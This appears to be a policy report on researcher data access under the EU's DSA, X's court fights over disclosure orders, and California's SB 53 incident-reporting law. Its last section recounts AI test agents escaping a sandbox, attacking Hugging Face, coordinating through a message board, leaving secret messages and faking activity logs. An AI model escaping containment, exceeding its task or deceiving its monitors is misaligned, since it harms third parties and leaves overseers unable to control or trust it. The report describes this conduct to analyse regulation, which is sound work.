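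Researchers got a faster result by suing X themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, wanted to study foreign interference and networks of automated accounts around Hungary's 2026 election, but X refused it access. On 17 February, a Berlin court ordered X to provide its public data through the API, without a quota, until the end of June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). A researcher studying an election cannot wait two years for the Commission to finish a case. But the order covered only one organisation's project, and the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can generally enforce the DSA themselves.

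In July the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches. X promised free access and faster decisions, and agreed that its terms would no longer ban eligible researchers from scraping. It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

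The plan leaves X considerable freedom. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes" of data without saying what that means. Removing a ban from its terms also does not stop X from blocking scrapers technically.

### What Meta and TikTok leave out

In October 2025 the Commission also reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made researchers go through burdensome procedures and often gave them partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with EU privacy law, and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta's commitments of November 2026 concern users' complaints and appeals. They do not deal with researcher access. TikTok has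 made binding commitments on its advertising archive.

Bekavac and Palmieri tested how much the two companies' official research tools leave out. They set up accounts that posed as ordinary users during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed these accounts, then looked for the same posts through the research tools. An auditor uses the same method when comparing a firm's reports with a sample of its raw logs.

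On Instagram, 49.35% of the posts were missing because their accounts had too few followers for Meta to include them. Both tools also added new posts up to four days late, so researchers never saw Stories, which disappear after 24 hours. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok had often removed the unavailable posts for breaking its rules, so someone studying illegal content would find many of the most relevant posts missing.

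The tools also left out information about the remaining posts. TikTok sends a user's browser 186 pieces of data about a post but gives researchers only 32. Some of the missing items will be technical details that no researcher needs, but others are labels showing that a platform had moderated a post or reduced its reach, which researchers need to study the platform's own conduct.

These percentages describe what the test accounts saw on two feeds during two elections, and ordinary users may see a different mix. Even so, a gap this large would be hard to explain by the choice of accounts alone.

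Privacy is a better reason for leaving out small accounts than it was for X's restrictions. Someone with 50 followers may not expect a university to collect their posts, even if their profile is public. But all the posts in the test had appeared in feeds where Instagram or TikTok recommends content to strangers, which makes it difficult for either platform to argue that they are too private for researchers.

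### Access to data that is not public

Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply under Article 40(4) for data that platforms do not publish, which could include how often a recommendation system showed a harmful video to teenagers. National regulators decide on these applications, so a platform can no longer reject a researcher on its own. Many requests go to Ireland's regulator because most of the very large platforms have their European headquarters there, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act*.

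Researchers have to request specific data without knowing what a platform collects. An applicant might ask for a record of every time the system recommended a video, then learn that the company keeps only daily totals. Researchers must also protect the data with strict legal and technical safeguards, which is easier for a large university than for a small non-profit.

The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request. It can do so if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then decides whether to change the request.

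## X Corp's court challenges to disclosure orders in Australia and California

In Australia and California, X argued that it did not have to give the regulator the report at all, whereas in Europe it disputed how much data it had to share with researchers. It lost in Australia after three years and won most of what it wanted in California. The California case matters more for AI because xAI, the AI company that now owns X, is using a similar argument against a law on training data.

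### The Australian notice

The Australian government sets "basic online safety expectations" for social media companies, such as limiting access to certain harmful material and keeping a complaints system. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, a company can't be fined for falling short of these expectations. But the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can send it a list of questions about what it is doing to meet them, and can seek a penalty if it doesn't answer. The list is called a "transparency notice", a kind of information order, and the company must answer in the form the notice specifies, as far as it can.

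In February 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, sent notices to Google, Twitter, Twitch, TikTok and Discord. Twitter's contained 31 questions about child sexual abuse material on its service. Most asked first for a yes, a no or a number and then for an explanation, according to *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (Wheelahan, 2026). This format makes gaps easy to see, because general prose cannot substitute for a number, but it does not guarantee useful explanations. The Conversation's *Australia has fined X Australia over child sex abuse material concerns* reports that Google received a warning for answering specific questions too generically.

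Twitter had 35 days, until 29 March, to answer. Two weeks before the deadline, it merged into X Corp, another of Elon Musk's companies. X Corp sent a report on the last day, but eSafety's *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2023) lists 14 questions that it did not properly answer. It left some boxes blank and gave incomplete or inaccurate answers in others. The missing information included how long X took to respond to reports of abuse and what it used to detect abuse material, according to JURIST's *Australian regulator fines X for failing to cooperate with child sexual abuse* (2023).

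The Commissioner's office sent follow-up questions on 6 April, and X answered them on 5 May. Many of the answers showed that X had held the information all along. The Act requires a company to answer only as far as it can, much as American carmakers need not send early warning data they do not have. Without the second set of answers, X could more easily have said that it had nothing more to give.

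The Commissioner had X's fuller answers 72 days after sending the notice. The next three years of litigation were about whether X should be penalised for not giving them on time.

### Whether the duty survived the merger

In September 2023 the Commissioner gave X an infringement notice for A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each of the 37 days between the deadline and X's second set of answers. An infringement notice lets a company avoid court by paying a set sum. X did not pay, and eSafety sued for a civil penalty. X brought its own case, arguing that it had never been required to answer the disclosure notice.

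The notice was addressed to Twitter, Inc. X Corp argued that Twitter, Inc. had ceased to exist in the merger, and that X Corp was a separate company that had received no notice of its own. This was a serious legal argument, since a court should be careful about penalising one company for ignoring an order sent to another. It was less convincing on the facts, because X Corp itself had answered the notice two weeks after the merger.

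Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected the argument in October 2024. According to Henning's *X loses case against eSafety over child sexual abuse material notice*, he held that a foreign company's status includes its liabilities as well as its "mere existence". Twitter's duty to answer was one of the liabilities X Corp had taken on.

X appealed, and its barrister argued that the judge had been wrong to find that the duty continued once Twitter no longer existed, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses Australian legal fight against eSafety Commissioner*. In July 2025 three judges of the Full Federal Court dismissed every ground of the appeal. CADE's *Australian Federal Court upholds online safety rnforcement against X Corp* says the ruling made X responsible for the notice as Twitter's legal successor. If X had won, a foreign company could have escaped a regulator's questions by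 merging with another company before the deadline, and the regulator would have had to start again.

### The penalties for X and Telegram

X then settled, admitting that it had left all or part of three questions blank and had answered eleven others less fully than it could have. The Commissioner had also counted 14 such questions in 2023. She had alleged that some answers were untruthful or inaccurate as well, but the agreed declaration covers only missing and incomplete answers, so no court has decided whether any answers were false.

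On 21 May 2026 Wheelahan approved a penalty of A$650,000, out of a maximum of A$687,500, plus A$100,000 towards the Commissioner's costs. He accepted in X's favour that the breach was short, that the notice was the first of its kind Twitter had received, and that the way X stored its data made the questions slow to answer. But he wanted a penalty near the maximum so that a company of X's size would not treat it as "a cost of doing business".

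The penalty probably does not achieve this. It was only A$39,500 more than the infringement notice X had declined to pay three years earlier, and X may well have spent more than that penalty on lawyers. The Act did not allow the judge to impose a much larger one. By contrast, a company that breaches one of Australia's mandatory industry standards for online services faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia's eSafety Commissioner*, which covers a separate dispute over one of those standards.

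X's answers remain secret. Wheelahan kept them off the public court file because they describe how X detects abuse material, and offenders could use them to avoid detection. Publishing them could therefore help people commit the crimes the notice was about, which is a better reason for secrecy than Tesla gave for redacting nearly all of its crash narratives.

Telegram, a messaging service, received a larger infringement notice, for A$957,780, in February 2025. The Commissioner had asked it about terrorist material and child abuse material, and it answered more than five months late. Telegram said that it had already answered every question, that the penalty concerned only the timing, and that it would appeal. The penalty is roughly A$6,000 for each day of delay, well under half the daily figure for X, although X had sent a partial report on time. Neither amount is large enough to make an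 unwilling company answer promptly.

### What AB 587 required

In California, X attacked the law itself. The state passed AB 587 in September 2022 for social media companies with revenue of at least $100 million a year. They had to publish their terms of service and send the state attorney general a report twice a year. The report had to state whether the company's terms defined each of these categories, and how:

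- hate speech or racism
- extremism or radicalisation
- disinformation or misinformation
- harassment
- foreign political interference
- distribution of controlled drugs, which the legislature added later

Companies also had to describe their policies on these categories and supply figures. For posts it had flagged as hate speech, for example, a platform had to report how many it acted on, how many people had seen or shared them, and how many users had appealed. Companies faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day for omitting or misrepresenting required information.

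X sued in September 2023 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continued. The trial judge refused, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision for the provisions on the listed categories.

The dispute was about how strictly the court should examine the law under the First Amendment, which protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. American courts use three main tests for laws that compel companies to disclose information:

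| Test | What the state must show | Application in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, pursued by narrowly tailored means | The appeals court, for AB 587's categories |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, going no further than necessary | The appeals court, for Oregon's drug-price reports; the trial judge, for California's training-data law |
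| *Zauderer* | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, with no undue burden, for "purely factual and uncontroversial" information | The trial judge, for AB 587, before the appeals court reversed him |

The last test is named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised for clients. The Court held that the state could require lawyers who offered "no win, no fee" terms to say whether a losing client would still owe court costs. Both of the more lenient tests apply to commercial speech, which courts traditionally define as speech that proposes a sale.

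### Why the court blocked the category reports

The trial judge thought AB 587 easily passed the *Zauderer* test because it only required companies to identify policies they already had. The appeals court disagreed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024) explained that the reports were not advertisements and that the companies had no economic motive for making them. The reports also went beyond the terms on which a platform offers its service, because they would reveal the company's views on politically contested subjects, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation.

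California replied that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith answered that it matters what the law makes transparent. For example, a law might require a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Smith said this disclosure would not be commercial speech, even though some users might choose a platform based on it.

The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. Smith suggested that the state could have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories of content, without making them define those categories publicly, or asked for a sample of removed posts without the reasons for their removal. He did not say that either version would be lawful.

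The decision was broader than it first appears, because it covered the figures as well as the definitions, and the number of posts a company removed is a fact. But a company has to decide what hate speech is before it can count it, and the figures would show how it had applied that view. The trial judge's point about existing policies applies better to the definitions than to the figures, which a company would have to compile for the state.

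The court left open whether California could require companies to report their terms of service and their general methods of enforcement. It distinguished California's law from Texas and Florida laws that required information about moderation without listing controversial subjects. In February 2025 California settled the case, agreeing not to enforce the category provisions and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal fees.

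### xAI's case against the training-data law

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, though it has also published a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and had posted their summaries by January (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

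xAI makes three claims: that the law compels speech, that it takes trade secrets without compensation, and that it is too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Someone who wants medical advice from a chatbot, for example, might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. On vagueness, he noted that xAI complained that the law did not define "dataset" but used the word easily throughout its own complaint.

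Bernal's decision was cautious. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win. His emphasis on consumer choice is also hard to reconcile with Smith's example of the managers' politics, since Smith had rejected the idea that information becomes commercial speech whenever it might influence a customer. The better distinction is that the size and source of a dataset are facts about a product, while AB 587 required companies to give their views on contested subjects.

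xAI does not accept that this distinction is enough. In March 2026 it set out its position in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed with the Supreme Court in a case about drug prices. It argues that the First Amendment protects a company's choice to withhold facts as well as opinions. On its account, a state may add facts to an advertisement to stop it misleading people, but that does not justify making a silent company speak. Otherwise, xAI says, a state could make Hermès explain how it chooses which customers may buy a Birkin bag.

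The drug case concerns an Oregon law that requires manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency, including written justifications for certain prices. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the law against the industry's free-speech challenge in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, with an opinion by Koh (2025) and one judge partly dissenting. According to *What you don't know can hurt you*, in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, the decision reserves strict scrutiny for reports that require a political or ideological statement. The manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* lists the request as pending.

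xAI is right to ask where the power to demand product information would end. At the Ninth Circuit hearing on its own appeal, on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest put much the same question to California's lawyer, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. But xAI's alternative has the opposite problem. Sokhansanj notes that its logic could also threaten ordinary disclosure rules in finance, environmental protection, and health and safety.

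Twenty-eight scholars and civil society groups joined a brief defending the law. The brief compares the summaries to ingredient lists and nutrition labels, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against governments, also supports California. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. That may be true of a detailed list, but California says that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

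The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force.

### How far the argument reaches incident reports

No company appears to have sued over the incident-reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could still affect all three laws. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AB 2013, told Transformer that xAI would probably lose but that a win could have enormous consequences.

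Most of a critical safety incident report would probably survive a legal challenge under the existing decisions. The date, the account of what happened and the note on internal use are facts about the developer's own system, and reporting them doesn't require the developer to give an opinion on a political question.

The developer must also explain why the event qualifies as an incident. If a model forged an activity log, for example, the developer may have to say that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers disagree about how to judge such risks, so a company could argue that the state is forcing it to endorse a contested theory of AI danger. The Ninth Circuit accepted a related argument in August 2024, when it blocked a California requirement that online platforms write reports on the risks their services posed to children. The court said the requirement made companies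 act as censors for the state, according to AEI.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because platforms had to judge whether other people's lawful speech was harmful for the child-safety reports, while a developer filing an incident report assesses a fault in its own system. The Oregon decision also helps the state, because the court allowed a law that requires companies to give reasons as well as numbers. A drug company's explanation for a price rise is probably at least as open to dispute as an engineer's explanation of why a forged log was dangerous.

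The court treated AB 587's reports as compelled speech even though they went to the attorney general. But those reports were meant for the public, and Smith took into account the backlash a company would face whatever definition it chose. California keeps AI incident reports confidential, so a developer would struggle to show that its report exposed it to public pressure. Confidentiality also weakens the claim about trade secrets. Sokhansanj describes the limits on publication in California's incident law, SB 53, as a "safety valve" for such claims.

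Bernal upheld the training-data summaries for now because they inform customers, but California could not defend confidential incident reports that way, since customers cannot read them. The state would have to argue that officials need the reports to prevent deaths and other serious harm. That is a stronger interest than helping people choose a chatbot, and even xAI acknowledges in its brief that health and safety warnings may deserve more lenient treatment. But a product warning is different from a confidential report to an emergency agency, and xAI could accept such warnings while still opposing the reports.

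The parts of AI laws that require public statements are more open to legal challenge. A rule that made developers publish how many times their models had spread "misinformation" would repeat AB 587's main weakness, because each company would have to decide what counts as misinformation. Requiring them to publish how often model weights were stolen or monitoring programs were disabled would not raise the same problem.

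A developer with a plausible free-speech claim could also stop reporting quickly. In the AB 587 case, the Ninth Circuit held that even a brief loss of First Amendment rights is irreparable injury, so X did not have to show that the reports would make it lose customers or money. An injunction against an incident-reporting law could keep reports from the state until the case ended. In Australia, X gave the Commissioner its answers before the courts considered whether it had to.

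## California's incident law and the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident was the first public test of the incident-reporting duty in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. State officials said the law did not require OpenAI to report, so free-speech arguments like X's never came up.

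### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
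4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as theft or assault if a person did it.

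A developer must send a short report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk to life, the developer must warn the appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. The state could learn from them about risks from an unreleased model before anything goes wrong. However, the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a rule gives companies a reason to assess risks less rigorously, or not at all.

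The internal-use summaries, like incident reports, are exempt from public records requests. The Office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause allowing this does not mention the summaries. The Office must also restrict the summaries to staff who need them. These limits sensibly protect information that a hacker would want, but they may keep legislators from seeing some of the state's best evidence about unreleased models.

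Only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It applies if they fail to file a required incident report, fail to publish or send a document that the law requires, make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fail to follow their own published safety framework.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way as California, according to Arnold and Llerena, so an event outside the definition in one state is outside it in all three. New York's 72-hour deadline and the Illinois attorney general's role in receiving reports make no difference to such an event, although one of the outside auditors that Illinois will require might still come across it.

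### How the definition narrowed

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Governor Newsom had vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

Early versions of SB 53 had a much wider reporting trigger than the final law. The July 2025 version would have required developers to report any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone got hurt, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee then added a fifth kind of incident. The table compares the August version of the bill with the law Newsom signed in September.

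| Event | Bill in August 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
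| Deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it | Always reportable | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |

Trade groups had pushed to change these definitions. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and allow more time for investigation. Another group, the Chamber of Progress, objected that companies could face investigation over what a model might do rather than what it had done.

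The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected more specifically in August that a developer would have to file a report if a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, even if the employee changed nothing. The group expected such rules to produce too many reports. It also asked whether "discovering" an incident meant suspecting it, reasonably believing it had happened or confirming it, a fair question that the final law leaves open.

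The bill changed substantially on 5 September. Its author had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also made assessments of internal-use risk confidential, whereas the earlier version would have required developers to publish them. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

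The new wording is therefore hard to attribute to any one company. OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic supported it. The Business Software Alliance reasonably objected to a rule that covered every accidental exposure of the weights, but legislators could have addressed this with an exception for harmless mistakes by staff. Instead, they wrote a rule that doesn't require a company to report the theft of its most capable model, even by a foreign government, if nobody is hurt.

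The trade groups asked for further changes, including at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and repeated that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. This last objection was weak by then, because the bill already let a developer send a short first report and amend it later.

New York's penalties shrank too. When California was debating SB 53, New York's bill still had maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York's final law reduced them to $1 million and $3 million.

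### The breach

OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach followed in June and July, during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from launching cyberattacks, because those filters would have hidden what the models could do. It had also confined the AI agents taking the test to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

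The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages for the sandbox, and used it to get onto OpenAI's research network and then the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only inside the test.

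Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that the attack had involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The next day it said its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

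In late August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an outside report on the breach. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. On 4 September Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The parts of the definition on model weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody reported one, so they don't apply. It is harder to tell whether the part on harm from a catastrophic risk does. The conduct the law lists includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, but the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. In 2025, the Business Software Alliance pointed out that the bill did not make clear whether the harm itself had to reach that level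 or whether smaller harm from the same kind of risk would count. The final wording leaves this open, though Arnold and Llerena take the stricter reading.

The remaining requirement is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might have just used every means available to finish the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood report makes this requirement much easier to satisfy, because an agent that fakes its activity log is plainly interfering with its developer's monitoring.

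The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reads this as excluding incidents during the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than to make its agents deceive the company or attack a real business. Their reading fits the statute better, since the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. On KQED's reading, a developer would not have to report anything its models did during a test, however unexpected.

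The hardest requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the financial harm was limited and fell far short of mass casualties. However, hundreds of agents escaped a sandbox and attacked a real company, which OpenAI had not expected. This is at least some evidence that a more damaging attack was more likely than OpenAI had thought. But the statute does not specify whether to measure the increase against the developer's earlier expectations, the previous model or something else.

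A developer may also be unable to tell whether risk has increased until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it.

State officials had fewer doubts about whether the breach had to be reported. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is reasonable, since AI companies presumably face phishing attempts and stolen passwords as other businesses do, and a small state office could not usefully review them all. But this attack was far from routine, because an OpenAI model carried it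 out. Snow also spoke before the outside report revealed the faked logs. That evidence makes the case for requiring a report stronger than his answer suggests, though still uncertain.

The August 2025 version of the bill would probably have required a report of the breach. It covered cases where a developer lost control of a model and this damaged property, and it covered deception without requiring proof of increased risk. The faked logs alone might have been reportable.

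If SB 53 applied, the report would have been due by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after OpenAI announced its models' role. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the latest date would have been 24 July. Either deadline could have been earlier, depending on what OpenAI knew before its announcement. If the irregular activity in May was already a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have passed by mid-June, before the period the outside investigators examined.

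OpenAI could have satisfied the law with a report to the state that left out how secure the sandbox was, how long the agents had been loose before anyone noticed, and whether similar incidents had happened before. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches publicly, but KQED points out that no such rule covers the developer whose model did the hacking.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed, but this is only partly true of incident reporting. Starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. That requirement does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to initiate any change to it themselves.

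There is no public record of whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. The Office's first annual summary, due in January 2027, will not name companies. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and what outsiders could not examine

OpenAI disclosed more to the public than SB 53 would have required it to report to the state. It named one of the models, said it had switched off the safety filters, and described how the agents got out. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

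OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the breach, since other developers may have had similar incidents and kept quiet. Arnold and Llerena note that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose attract more scrutiny than those that do not. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it completely secret. OpenAI had not disclosed the German incident before Reuters reported it.

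OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate, which no law required. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They also did not examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew at the time.

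The investigators stated these limits in their report. The narrow scope may have helped them publish within about six weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and their findings on the message board and the faked logs are valuable. But the report covers the agents' actions in much more detail than those of OpenAI's staff. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, praised the report but said it left open what the company knew and when. Although Honda commissioned its own audit, its auditor had more freedom on this point and established that an employee had noticed the fault in Honda's reporting system three years earlier.

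### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor such models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of attacks by AI agents.

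Some people suspected OpenAI's motives for requesting more regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that the extra compliance costs could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he added that the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it was trying to limit state regulation, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

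The argument that regulation protects large companies from competition is weaker for SB 53 than for most regulation. The law covers only developers that train models above a very high computing threshold, and the bill's supporters said these companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would not normally have to comply. New rules could still hurt a company that has just crossed the threshold, especially if they applied to developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

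OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is more worrying. Its proposal covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information, which fits the Hugging Face breach. But it would not cover a model that faked its logs or tried to copy its own weights inside OpenAI, because no third party would be involved. The public is least likely to hear about these incidents, since there is no outside victim to report them.

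Calvin welcomed the request and said that many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. But the legislative session was in its final days, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the law stayed the same.

### The Midas Project's allegations

In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking a different part of SB 53. Forlini (2026) describes the group's analysis in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

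SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow those frameworks. OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits it to assessing each new model for four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI must then place the model in one of three tiers, which determines the safeguards required. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not publish tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

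OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It explained that an older document, its Preparedness Framework, remained the basis for managing serious risks, and that the May framework showed how its practices matched legal requirements. This is a plausible defence for hacking. OpenAI had assessed Astra under the older framework and given it the highest rating, "critical", so the missing tier might be only a difference in labels. (Under the August 2025 version of SB 53, a model reaching such a rating for the first time would probably have been reportable in itself.)

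The defence is less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not cover. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework when it releases a new model. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed these models for loss of control, and it seems to have broken its own framework if it did not assess them. OpenAI might still argue that it covered loss of control elsewhere under another name, and only a court could settle the question.

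The Midas Project could make this case because the framework and the reports on new models are public. No outside group could check in the same way whether OpenAI had filed the required incident reports.

### The attorney general's investigation

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a kind of information order, about incidents involving the company and its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena does not depend on whether the breach met SB 53's definition, and it can cover the months and decisions that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out.

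Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance. Bonta blames the breach on the lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

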